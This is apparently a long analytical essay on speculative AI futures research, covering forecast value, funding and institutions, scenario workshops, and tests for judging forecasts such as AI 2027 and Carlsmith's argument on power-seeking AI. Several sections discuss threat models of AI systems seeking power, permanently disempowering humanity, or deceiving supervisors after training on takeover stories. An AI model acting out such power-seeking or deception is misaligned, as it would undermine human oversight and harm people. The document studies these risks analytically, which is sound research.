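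Part of Karnofsky's case for speculative work is that when hardly anyone has thought carefully about an important question, even a reasonable first attempt may help a lot. 80,000 Hours estimates that probably only dozens of people work full-time on macrostrategy related to AI. It credits such researchers with raising the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, which Anthropic now takes seriously. But 80,000 Hours encourages people to enter the field, and it chose its own examples. Those examples show that the researchers had influence without showing that anyone made better decisions. A question may also be neglected because nobody can make progress on it.

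### What a study is worth

Even good research is useful only if it can change what somebody does. Suppose a government can prepare for fast AI progress at a cost of 10. Preparing saves 50 if progress is fast and nothing if it is slow. If fast progress has a 15% chance, the expected saving is 7.5, so the government shouldn't prepare. It should prepare only if the chance is above 20%.

Now suppose it can commission a study that will be right 70% of the time, whether progress turns out to be fast or slow. The chance that the study predicts fast progress is

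0.15 × 0.7 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.36

If the study predicts fast progress, the chance of fast progress is 0.105/0.36, or about 29%. The government should then prepare, for an expected gain of 0.29 × 50 − 10, or about 4.6. If the study predicts slow progress, the government does nothing, as it would have done without the study. The study is therefore worth 0.36 × 4.6, or about 1.65. If the units are millions of dollars, the government should pay up to about $1.65 million for it.

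| How often the study is right | Chance of fast progress if the study predicts it | Should the government then prepare? | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 18% | No | 0 |
| 70% | 29% | Yes | 1.65 |
| 90% | 61% | Yes | 4.55 |
| 100% | 100% | Yes | 6 |

The study that is right 55% of the time provides some information, but it is worth nothing because it never changes the decision. A study has to be right more than about 59% of the time to be worth anything.

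A study's value also depends on what people believed beforehand. The 70% study is useful only to someone who gives fast progress a chance of between about 10% and 37%. Someone below that range shouldn't prepare, and someone above it should, whatever the study predicts. Someone as sceptical as Newport could therefore reasonably decline to fund a study that would be well worth the money to somebody less certain.

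Bad research can do harm even if it is free. Suppose a study is right 55% of the time, but so well written that officials believe it is right 70% of the time. They will prepare whenever it predicts fast progress, and lose about 0.5 on average by following it. This is the most serious problem for the third premise, because nobody knows how accurate speculation about the world after AGI is. Forecasters have predicted AI test scores well a year ahead, but predictions about society have been much less accurate.

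Research can also be valuable without changing anyone's probabilities, if it finds a better option. Suppose it finds a way to prepare that costs 5 instead of 10. The government should then prepare even at a 15% chance of fast progress. The expected gain is 2.5, which is more than the 70% study is worth. The early start on verification that Kokotajlo's team added to its plan is one such option, and it could be useful to governments that disagree with the team's dates.

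### Attention to present harms

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, harms such as discrimination, job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than a takeover by AI. Some critics add that talk of extinction makes it harder to discuss anything else. *Prospect*'s *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes the frenzied debate after a junior researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. It cites the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about who gets treated as an expert in the news coverage. The article says interviewers too readily believe people from the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and either ignore critics or label them sceptics.

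This complaint is fair, since knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an authority on how societies respond to it. But it is mostly about news coverage. A frightening scenario can take up a lot of newspaper space and ministers' time, whereas moving a few dozen macrostrategy researchers to discrimination or employment would add little to the work already being done there.

Some evidence suggests that the public can worry about both AI's existential risks and its immediate harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes without making them less concerned about immediate harms. But ministers have limited time, and the experiments didn't test what governments do.

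Speculative research can do greater harm when protection against one danger makes another worse. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of limiting powerful AI to a few closely watched developers. This might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave many products dependent on the same few models. Releasing models openly has the opposite effects. A government that bases its policy on a mistaken scenario could therefore worsen the harms that people already face.

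The two author teams found many policies that avoid this conflict. Both teams support independent audits, whistleblower protections, more technical expertise in government, and enough disclosure to stop a company from automating AI research in secret. Speculation that leads to measures like these takes little away from work on present problems. For proposals such as strict licensing, though, governments must judge which danger is greater.

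### Forecasts that change events

Unlike a weather forecast, a published forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. This effect, called reflexivity, can be useful. Moore's law began in the 1960s as an observation about how fast the number of components on a chip was growing. The American semiconductor industry later built its technology roadmaps around it, so chipmakers, investors and governments could plan for the same pace. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't match that pace. Sarma and colleagues think shared AI timelines could similarly help coordinate safety research and regulation. But an optimistic forecast can also attract money and talent that speed up AI development, whether or not people are prepared for it.

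A warning can prevent what it predicts. If a company improves its security because of a scenario about a stolen model, and nobody steals the model, the scenario will seem to have been wrong.

Scenarios about AI have reached politicians. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, though it isn't clear that this changed any policy. When the team published its follow-up, Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen. Toby Ord had a clearer route to influence. According to 80,000 Hours, the UN Secretary-General's office invited him to advise on existential risk after he wrote *The Precipice*, and he contributed to a major UN report that called for AI regulation. The UN might have called for regulation without him, though.

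Warnings from the industry can get a faster response. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called the same day for a pause in advanced AI development.

A scenario may also have moved share prices. In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a story set in 2028, in which AI replaces so many office workers that it causes a financial crisis. Press reports linked it to falls in the shares of software and payments companies on the next trading day. Many things affect share prices at once, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the story caused.

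The most worrying possibility is that stories about an AI race encourage one. Suppose a government would prefer that both it and its rival hold back, but fears being the only one to do so. The payoffs might be:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 10 | −4 |
| Government races | 8 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival races, holding back has an expected payoff of 10 − 14*p* and racing has one of 8 − 6*p*. The government does better by holding back only if *p* is below 25%, so a persuasive story that raises its estimate from 20% to 30% is enough to make it race. If the rival's officials read the same story and reason the same way, both will race, and each will think the other's choice confirmed the story.

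Conversely, a believable account of a verified agreement, such as Plan A, could lower both estimates and make restraint more attractive. So it matters whether authors present a race as inevitable. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticises technology leaders for presenting superintelligence itself as inevitable while claiming that only they can keep people safe from it. Wang said that superintelligence was arriving, but he also urged his industry to question the assumption that it is inevitable.

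These stories also end up in the training data of AI systems. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with the AI entrepreneur, Mounk mentions the worry that models trained on stories of AI takeover might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with such stories and one without, and comparing how often each deceives its supervisors. If the model trained on the stories deceived them more often, developers could leave the stories out of the training data, and authors could keep writing them for people.

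## How the work is organised

Over the past 20 years, people have done speculative research on AI at a university institute, at a charitable funder, in small non-profits and in government. The setting affects which questions they can take up, how long they can spend on them, and whether anyone acts on the answers.

### The university institute

Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 as a three-year project, and it lasted 19 years. Anders Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it began without the prestige, track record or clear discipline that academic funders like. It survived because a donor, James Martin, paid for it through the Oxford school that bore his name.

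For the first few years Bostrom had only three salaried researchers, and they had to produce work that other academics would recognise. They published 40 journal papers in less than two years, though Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of the output may have been produced more for grants than for the institute's own aims.

By 2016 the institute required a question to be critically important for humanity's future, unduly neglected, and open to some approach that might at least yield a useful insight. Researchers tried to show that progress on a topic was possible, attract other people to it, and move on. Around 2010, for example, most of them stopped working on the ethics of human enhancement because catastrophic risks and AI seemed likely to matter more. The AI governance team, which began in 2017, left the university in 2021 and became GovAI. *Superintelligence* started as one chapter of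 a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009. The chapter grew for five years, which would hardly have been possible if he had promised a funder particular results.

Oxford makes it almost impossible to fire anyone, so the institute offered contracts of two or three years and took chances on eccentrics. It offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. Sandberg thinks this favoured people who loved the work over careerists. It may also have put off people who needed a steady income.

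The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024 despite having received large donations. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, but much of this went unspent because the faculty restricted hiring. Sandberg says it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and it later declined to renew the remaining contracts.

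Sandberg accepts some of the blame. He says the institute neglected university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept its informal structure too long as it grew to about 40 staff. But the claim that bureaucracy slowly stifled the institute comes from the institute's side. In a brief statement reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, Oxford thanks the researchers and gives no reason for the decision.

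AI companies, governments and non-profits now study topics that once depended on a small group in one philosophy department, as the Future of Humanity Institute noted in its closing statement. This is good evidence of the institute's influence, although, as Sandberg says, others often did most of the work of building these fields.

### The funder that studies its own assumptions

Karnofsky's 2016 case for making AI a priority relied largely on undocumented conversations. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, later had its staff write long public reports on the assumptions behind its grants. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain. Cotra drew on his work for her biological anchors model, and Davidson's takeoff model built on hers.

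Funders can use estimates of when AGI will arrive to decide what to pay for. Funding doctoral students and new professorships makes sense if AGI is 30 years away, but most of that money will come too late if it is five years away. The researchers are therefore writing for a funder who can act on their findings. But the funder has also committed money and reputation to certain answers, and the researchers know which ones.

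One remedy is to pay outsiders for opposing arguments. In 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views on AI. The fund ended when FTX collapsed two months later. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for essays on when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. One winning essay argued that real interest rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI within 30 years.

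A contest like this attracts critics the funder has never met, which is its main advantage over asking colleagues. But the funder still chooses the judges, and a clever essay can win without changing any grants. It would help if funders published their probabilities before and after the contest, along with any changes to their spending.

### Small teams

In 2025 the AI Futures Project had five staff. It asked donors for $1.9–4.7 million to continue until the end of 2026 and hire up to five more people (AI Futures Project, 2025). It raised about $4.5 million. The team told donors they would be betting on its members rather than on any particular activity. It gave each possible activity a probability of becoming a priority, such as 50–75% for tabletop exercises and 25–50% for new endings to *AI 2027*.

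This freedom suits a fast-changing subject. Between the end of December 2025 and early October 2026, the AI Futures Project published 12 posts, including a new timelines model, two updates to its forecasts, a study of Chinese chipmaking equipment, proposals for American regulation, and Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee. But nine of the 12 had Kokotajlo or Lifland as an author, so the team depends heavily on two people. They also graded the predictions in *AI 2027*.

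Forethought is larger and works more like a research institute. According to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), its budget for 2026 was $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million for 16 if donors gave enough. Either way, that is about $320,000 a person, including overheads and events. The group studies subjects including coups that rely on AI, the governance of space, and deals between people and AI systems. According to its *Donate* page, it published more than 20 papers in its first year. It also employs someone to find people who will act on the findings, for instance by developing ways to check whether an AI system is secretly loyal to one person.

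Mia Taylor, a researcher at Forethought, says her manager gives her detailed feedback every week. A good manager can tell her that an argument is muddled, but not whether it is right about the future. Taylor used to do empirical research and misses the quicker feedback it gave her from reality. Speculative work sometimes feels to her like just writing in Google Docs, with no clear prospect of getting anywhere.

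Even so, 80,000 Hours guesses that people usually do better in such organisations than in universities or on their own, where they get less feedback and have fewer ways to influence decisions. Few organisations do this work, and they are small and selective, so someone with an unpopular approach may have to work alone.

### Government units

A foresight unit inside government has access to departments and experts that outsiders have to seek. Britain's Government Office for Science can give its scenarios directly to the departments that will use them and ask dozens of experts for help. Its scenarios leave out likelihoods and new government policy. Officials would also find it awkward to publish a story in which their own ministers cause a disaster, which Kokotajlo's team can do freely.

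Official work also tends to be slow. The Office took three years to replace its first set of AI scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 30 countries and international bodies contribute, came out in January 2025. Sarma and colleagues note that it needed two updates by November because AI was advancing too fast for annual reporting.

### Learning by writing

Researchers who can't run an experiment need another way to discover that they are wrong, and Karnofsky uses writing. His 2022 post "Learning By Writing" recommends reading only a little before writing down and defending a conclusion, however premature. Someone who has claimed in writing that AI will raise wages, for example, knows to look in a book on automation for the chapters that could prove the claim wrong. The writer next lists the weaknesses of the case, investigates one, and revises the conclusion or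 changes sides. After several rounds, other people comment on a draft.

In "Useful Vices for Wicked Problems", a post about questions with no clear answer and no obvious stopping point, Karnofsky defends some laziness and impatience. He skips a subquestion if it is hard and probably won't affect the conclusion, and he narrows a project if it is going to take far too long.

This is sensible, since research that can't change a decision has little value. But writers have to judge what will affect the conclusion before they have looked into it, so they may leave out something important. For example, the forecast from the original *AI 2027* timelines model depended heavily on the 10% speed-up per doubling, which looks like a detail one could safely skip.

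### A scenario in 75 minutes

Some researchers have turned scenario writing into a group exercise. AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, held a two-day online *Vignettes workshop* in 2021. Participants wrote short stories about the future or criticised other people's. The aim was to write something down and then improve it, so participants didn't need literary talent or even realistic views.

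*Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* describes a more structured version. Participants wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, then discussed it in groups of three. They asked one another when they would expect superintelligence if a colleague's scenario came true up to a given stage. For example, a participant might expect superintelligence in 2040, but move that date to 2031 if AI were doing half of all AI research by 2027, as in a colleague's scenario. The two would then know which evidence would bring their forecasts closer together.

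The organisers later shortened the exercise for The Curve, a conference in late 2024. The template, *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, gives people 35 minutes to describe how someone creates the first AGI and 40 minutes to describe what happens next. It suggests questions such as who gets there first, how far behind the others are, whether anyone steals the system, and what goals it has. Participants are supposed to give their best guess rather than entertain anyone or prove a point. The template also warns that any forecast this specific will be inaccurate.

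Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in a survey after the longer workshop called it a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. That is a good reason to hold another workshop, but it doesn't show that anyone's forecasts improved. The experiments on imagination suggest that spending an hour on one future could make it seem more likely than it is. The organisers could easily test whether forecasts improve by asking everyone for the same few forecasts before and after the workshop, then scoring them a year later.

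### Drafting with language models

RAND's review of AGI forecasting shows how much of this kind of writing AI can already do. Between October and December 2025, the lead researcher gave outlines and directions to language models from OpenAI and Google, and later to one from Anthropic. The models wrote drafts from what they had learned in training. Over dozens of rounds, Sarma and colleagues checked the drafts against the original sources, added recent publications, and asked for revisions. Finally, each of the four authors went through every reference, partly with the help of language models.

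They found three kinds of error:

- **Citations:** wrong years, quotations credited to the wrong people, and papers that did not exist.
- **Facts:** outdated information, separate concepts run together, and claims that sounded more confident than their sources.
- **Structure:** repetition, shifting terminology, and assertions without support.

Sarma and colleagues say the method let a small team produce a more comprehensive and rigorous review more quickly. That may be true, but they don't report how many hours they spent or how many errors they found, and nobody wrote a second review without AI for comparison. Their review describes a METR trial in which programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

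Checking a draft also catches some errors more easily than others. A reviewer who looks up an invented paper will find that it doesn't exist, but can't tell from the draft that the models left out an important one. Sarma and colleagues saw no sign that errors pushed the analysis in one direction, though they acknowledge that different models could share blind spots. The review recommends that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but models from three such organisations wrote most of it.

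### Funders, friends and employers

A handful of funders support much of this work. *Future of Humanity Institute*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, says that Open Philanthropy had given the institute more than $20 million by July 2022. Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, and the grantmaker Longview now recommend Forethought to donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the AI Futures Project $1.44 million. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), 86% of the roughly $34 million in grants that fund recommended that year was for work on AI. If two or three such funders share a mistaken view, researchers who could correct it may struggle to get funding.

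Sandberg replies that academic grants were worse because they had pushed the institute towards less important topics, whereas a funder that shared its aims let it choose its own. The AI Futures Project also received $3.05 million from private donors, more than twice what the fund gave it. Both points are fair, but a funder that shares a researcher's aims may also have the same blind spots.

The researchers also tend to know one another. Forethought's page for donors has four testimonials. One is from Kokotajlo, who says he would probably want to work there if he weren't at the AI Futures Project. The others are from an officer at Longview, Carlsmith (formerly of Open Philanthropy) and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who has also donated to the AI Futures Project. Sarma and colleagues warn that shared networks and incentives can lead forecasters and AI companies to make the same errors.

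This can greatly reduce the value of agreement. Suppose ten forecasters each have a typical error of ten years. If their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of about three years. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, the average has a typical error of more than seven years, slightly worse than the average of two independent forecasts.

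Friends in this field do criticise one another. Davidson, who wrote probably the most serious critique of Plan A, works at Forethought. People who agree on the basics can also get to the details sooner. But Davidson and Kokotajlo both take an intelligence explosion seriously, so their exchange tests ideas about how governments might control one and does little to test whether one will happen.

Peer review could bring in people from outside the circle, but most of the influential work appears on blogs, forums and forecasting sites rather than in journals. The usual defence is that publishing this way is faster. While RAND's team was drafting its review, four companies released major new models within 25 days. Writing for journals can also draw researchers away from the questions they think matter most, as happened in the Future of Humanity Institute's early years. But work can be reviewed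 without a journal. RAND's team got comments from Cotra and Kokotajlo, whose forecasts it was assessing, and from Narayanan, who doubts that AI will transform the economy so quickly.

Some authors also have a stake in the companies they write about. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic too. Forethought advises staff at AI companies about risks that its research has identified. Such ties can give authors knowledge that outsiders lack, since the companies hold most of the data on how much AI speeds up research. Former employees also don't always protect the company. Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, and Nanda credits him with trying to give up a large amount of money as a whistleblower.

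Concealed ties are harder to defend than disclosed ones. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics test that forecasters use to track AI progress, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Readers can allow for Karnofsky's interests because he discloses them, but the mathematicians could not consider OpenAI's involvement when they decided whether to contribute.

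## How to judge a piece of work before its future arrives

A minister who has to act on a forecast for 2035 before she can know whether it is right can still check whether it is definite, openly reasoned and useful to her. Careful work can still turn out wrong, so these checks are better at identifying bad work than at showing which forecasts are right.

### Seven tests

Imagine a report claiming that AI will put many British office workers out of work in the early 2030s. Here are seven tests, each with one way the report could fail it:

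1. The claim is precise. The report fails if it never says how many "many" is, because 50,000 and 5 million would then both fit.
2. The author marks the assumptions that carry the conclusion. It fails if everything depends on companies replacing staff within two years of AI being able to do their jobs, and only a footnote mentions this.
3. The conclusion survives reasonable changes to those assumptions. It fails if giving companies six years instead of two cuts the job losses from 3 million to 200,000.
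4. The people in it follow their incentives. It fails if ministers facing an election do nothing while millions of voters lose their jobs, and the author doesn't explain why.
5. The author states probabilities apart from the story. It fails if 20 vivid pages about a redundant accountant leave readers to guess how likely any of it is.
6. The author names near-term signs that would count against it. It fails if falling employment next year would mean that the losses have begun, and rising employment would mean only that they are late.
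7. Someone decides differently because of it. It fails if its only advice is to "prepare the workforce", which the government already meant to do.

The test of incentives comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario scrutiny. Sarma and colleagues recommend open sensitivity analysis, observable signs that should make planners reconsider, and forecasts that bear on particular choices. The tests about assumptions and confidence draw most on Muehlhauser's guide to "reasoning transparency", written for Open Philanthropy.

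### Showing the reasoning

Muehlhauser says that readers of any analysis want to know how they should change their views in response to it. To help them, he asks authors to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, show which considerations matter most, and say how confident they are in each major claim and why. He admits that he didn't always do this himself. For example, readers of his report on carbohydrates and obesity couldn't tell that randomised trials had influenced his conclusions most.

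An author may base a claim on a careful study of the evidence, a quick skim, the opinion of an expert whom the author can't assess, or a vague impression. Muehlhauser likes phrases such as "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", which scientific papers rarely contain. In one report he guessed that a better way of measuring sleep would cost $2–20 million to develop, and added that his cost figures came from vague memories of conversations, so readers know not to rely on the guess if much depends on it.

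He also told readers of a report on consciousness that he had accepted its four key assumptions before he began. Without that warning, they might have mistaken the assumptions for findings. Readers of *AI 2027* needed a similar warning that its date came mostly from judgement.

This kind of openness takes time. GiveWell's review of one malaria charity has 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser thinks that much documentation would not be worth the time for most analysts. Openness also does little to improve the reasoning itself, since an author can honestly report 90% confidence in a false claim.

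### Plausible, likely and useful

Many scenario writers don't aim for likelihood. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) describe scenario writing as a method that accepts that nobody can predict the future and aims for plausibility. They had 119 news consumers, content creators and technology developers write stories of about 300 words on how generative AI might harm the news environment in five years' time. They asked for creative, specific, believable and plausible scenarios, and paid a £2 bonus for the top tenth by those criteria.

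The criteria suit a study meant to collect many different worries. They are a poor guide to probability because detailed scenarios score higher on them. Plausibility also depends on who is judging. Kieslich and colleagues included laypeople partly because earlier studies had found that experts' foresight is prone to bias.

Sarma and colleagues want planners to concentrate on scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and demanding of preparation". By this standard, a useful scenario can be quite unlikely. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI gradually changes office work and a 5% chance that AI agents shut down the country's payment system. The government already has plans for the gradual change, and more planning would save £1 billion if that change happened. It has no plan for a shutdown, and having one would save £50 billion if the shutdown happened. On average, planning for the shutdown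 is then worth £2.5 billion, compared with £0.6 billion for more planning for the gradual change.

If the shutdown were less than 1.2% likely, planning for it would be worth less than planning for the gradual change. So even planners who only want useful scenarios need a rough idea of the odds, and a scenario described as plausible could have a 5% chance or a 0.5% chance.

### An argument in six steps

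Outside reviewers can apply these tests more strictly than an author would, but they need an argument whose steps they can examine separately. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) provides one. Carlsmith asks whether AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see it. His argument has six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones being true.

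Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith then worked, published reviews by 12 people, including Kokotajlo, Thorstad and the philosopher David Wallace. It later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to have 21 superforecasters assess the same premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Wallace | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 77% | 75% | 10% | 80% |
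| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Building it without unintended power-seeking is much harder than building a flawed version that looks attractive | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 30% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 95% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 75% | 5% |
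| This is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 98% | 98% | No answer | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 2% | 1% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. He called the estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He also conceded that his premises aren't precise enough for a prediction market. The trillion-dollar threshold is clear, but people could argue for a long time about whether an incentive is "strong".

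### What the spread tells a reader

The 12 reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares), a nearly four-million-fold difference. The median is about 3%, while the mean is about 17%, mostly because of high estimates from Soares and Kokotajlo. An average therefore reflects the choice of averaging method more than the level of risk.

The estimates for the separate premises are more informative. Kokotajlo and Thorstad almost agree about whether developers will be able to build such AI, but their estimates differ by a factor of 750 on how hard it is to avoid power-seeking and by a factor of 190 on whether humanity would lose power permanently. More news about AI capabilities would therefore do little to narrow their disagreement, though evidence about how often training produces power-seeking systems might do more.

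Reviewers can also agree on the total for opposite reasons. Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both gave 2%. Wallace thought such AI probably wouldn't be feasible by 2070, whereas the engineer thought there was a 90% chance it would be but expected warnings and corrections to prevent enormous damage. If such AI became feasible tomorrow and their other answers stayed the same, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%.

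Splitting an argument into premises may itself lower the final estimate. Kokotajlo's answers for the separate premises multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall answer was 1%. Part of the second gap may arise because the medians of separate answers needn't multiply to the median overall answer. People may also underestimate how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises came true, or may avoid giving probabilities near 100%.

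Soares and Lifland objected that one could instead list what humanity needs in order to survive. If a catastrophe requires six things, each with an 80% chance, its chance is 26%. If *survival* requires six such things, the chance of catastrophe is 74%. A vivid story tends to raise people's estimates and a long chain of premises may lower them, so it is worth trying the argument both ways.

Carlsmith changed his view only a little in response to the superforecasters' lower figure. Their written arguments mostly failed to persuade him, and he was unsure how far to defer to forecasters on such long-range questions. He also thought, fairly, that the last premise was largely a matter of ethics. But replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% raises the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so most of the disagreement is about what will happen.

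Open Philanthropy chose the 12 reviewers, so the range of their views doesn't show how experts in general are divided. It shows that informed people can study the same argument and still disagree widely. A reader who finds the 5% estimate convincing should be able to say which premise Thorstad misjudged, and a reader who finds it absurd should be able to say which premise Kokotajlo misjudged.

### Four works compared

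The table applies the seven tests to one example each of conceptual analysis, nearcasting, a single scenario and a set of scenarios.

| Test | *Superintelligence* | Magma nearcast | *AI 2027* | *AI Scenarios 2030* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise claim | Partly: takeoff speeds have durations, but intelligence has no unit | Pass: Magma is about a year from transformative AI and can delay 6–24 months | Pass: events and quantities have dates | Partly: scores run from 1 to 5, but "most cognitive tasks" is loose |
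| Marked assumptions | Pass: Bostrom states his theses about goals and his growth relation separately | Pass: Karnofsky lists them and says which is probably unrealistic | Partly: supplements give the inputs, but little reason for the 10% cut in each doubling time | Pass: the Office admits it assumes that capability drives adoption |
| Robust conclusion | Partly: the theses cover many designs, but takeoff speed hangs on recalcitrance | Partly: the advice on audits needs no lead over rivals, but the advice on staying ahead does | Fail: after corrections, one model's median moved by more than two years | Partly: the stories vary six factors, but one key finding follows from the scale |
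| Incentives | Pass: an AI's intermediate aims follow from what would help it | Fail: Magma and the IAIA are well-meaning and trust each other by assumption | Partly: the authors checked each step, but a reviewer finds the leaders too reckless | Fail: the UK government adds no policy as office jobs disappear |
| Separate probabilities | Fail: Bostrom gives no figure for the chance of disaster | Partly: Karnofsky rules out only takeover odds below 10% or above 90% | Pass: separate forecasts accompany the story | Fail: the Office leaves likelihoods out |
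| Signs against it | Fail: the argument has no deadline | Partly: readers can check the assumptions, but have no thresholds to use | Pass: the authors could grade their predictions for 2025 | Fail: users have to decide what to monitor |
| Changed decision | Unclear: it won a wide audience, which isn't a decision | Unclear: companies have paused training since, but after incidents of their own | Unclear: JD Vance read it, with no known effect on policy | Unclear: departments tested policies on the first set, but may not have changed them |

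Which tests a piece of work fails matters more than how many it fails. A security officer can use Karnofsky's advice to start slow projects early even if she doubts that anything like the IAIA will exist. A finance ministry that needs a date for its budget shouldn't take one from *AI 2027*.

Some failures are deliberate omissions that follow from the type of scenario being written. *Anticipating Impacts* cites a distinction between predictive scenarios about what will happen, exploratory scenarios about what can happen, and normative scenarios about how to reach a goal. The Government Office for Science was writing exploratory scenarios, so it left out probabilities and British policy. It tells departments to ask what they would need to measure to know which future they were heading for.

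A less obvious fault is that the Office presents an assumption as a finding. Its first key finding is that AI capabilities will continue to increase, as they do in all five stories. But even the lowest score on its capability scale means AI substantially better than that of 2026, so every story had to include an increase. The Office may well be right, but the stories' agreement isn't evidence for this.

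In the *AI 2027* scenario, superhuman coders make research five times as fast and produce a superhuman AI researcher in about four months. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027*, which also expects very fast progress, changes the assumed speed-up. It argues that laboratories are short of computing power for experiments more than of people to program them, and puts the speed-up between 1.2 and 3 times. Four months at five times the normal pace is 20 months' work, which would take about 7 months at three times the normal pace and about 17 months at 1.2 times.

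The next step is more sensitive to the assumed pace of research. In the scenario, the new researchers work at 25 times the normal pace for another four months, doing more than eight years' work. At only five times the normal pace, the same work would take 20 months. That would still be very fast progress, but governments would have much longer to react.

The reviewer also doubts the scenario's politics. Its American leaders are jubilant at the prospect of a decisive victory over China, but the reviewer thinks both governments would be frightened by anything that threatened nuclear deterrence. This is a good use of the test of incentives. The reviewer's criticism that the scenario's revenue assumptions were aggressive has held up less well so far, since OpenAI's reported revenue in September 2026 was ahead of them. Readers should test critics' assumptions as well as the scenario's.

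### Do rules discourage discovery?

Karnofsky defended nearcasting partly by arguing against rules of this kind. He thinks almost every rule about good inquiry has been broken by some good inquiry, and that many of the most valuable innovations came from people who didn't worry about their method's track record. Instrumental convergence, for example, came with no date, no probability and no sign to watch for, so an editor who insisted on all seven tests might have rejected it.

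He is probably right about discoveries, but people remember the rule-breakers who succeeded and forget the rest. Readers can avoid much of the conflict by applying the tests later, when somebody wants to spend money or change a law because of the idea. A rough first draft only needs to be interesting enough that someone wants to improve it.

A checklist can also favor timid work. A forecast that AI will do slightly better on next year's tests can be precise and easy to refute without telling anyone anything useful. Reviewers can catch this by asking whether the work would change a decision, or by applying RAND's requirement that a scenario be consequential. Researchers can also save their effort for the claims that matter. Muehlhauser once left a minor claim at "plausibly" rather than spend one to three hours checking it, because his report didn't depend on that claim.

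### Grading what nobody can check yet

Others may object to grading work whose accuracy is still unknown, because a grade implies knowledge the grader doesn't have. Two scenarios could pass all seven tests and still contradict each other. Suppose 20 of 100 scenarios are reliable enough to act on, and 18 of those pass, along with 32 of the other 80. A scenario that passes then has a 36% chance of being reliable, up from 20%. The real figures are unknown, but a pass justifies little more than reading further.

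Refusing to grade the work wouldn't stop people from relying on it. Carlsmith points out that people often bet on the future through their actions, even when they make no forecast. A funder still has to choose between proposals, and without open criteria she will probably go by the author's reputation or prose style.

Some faults are also visible at once. For example, titotal discovered that the *AI 2027* code didn't use the curve that *AI 2027* described.
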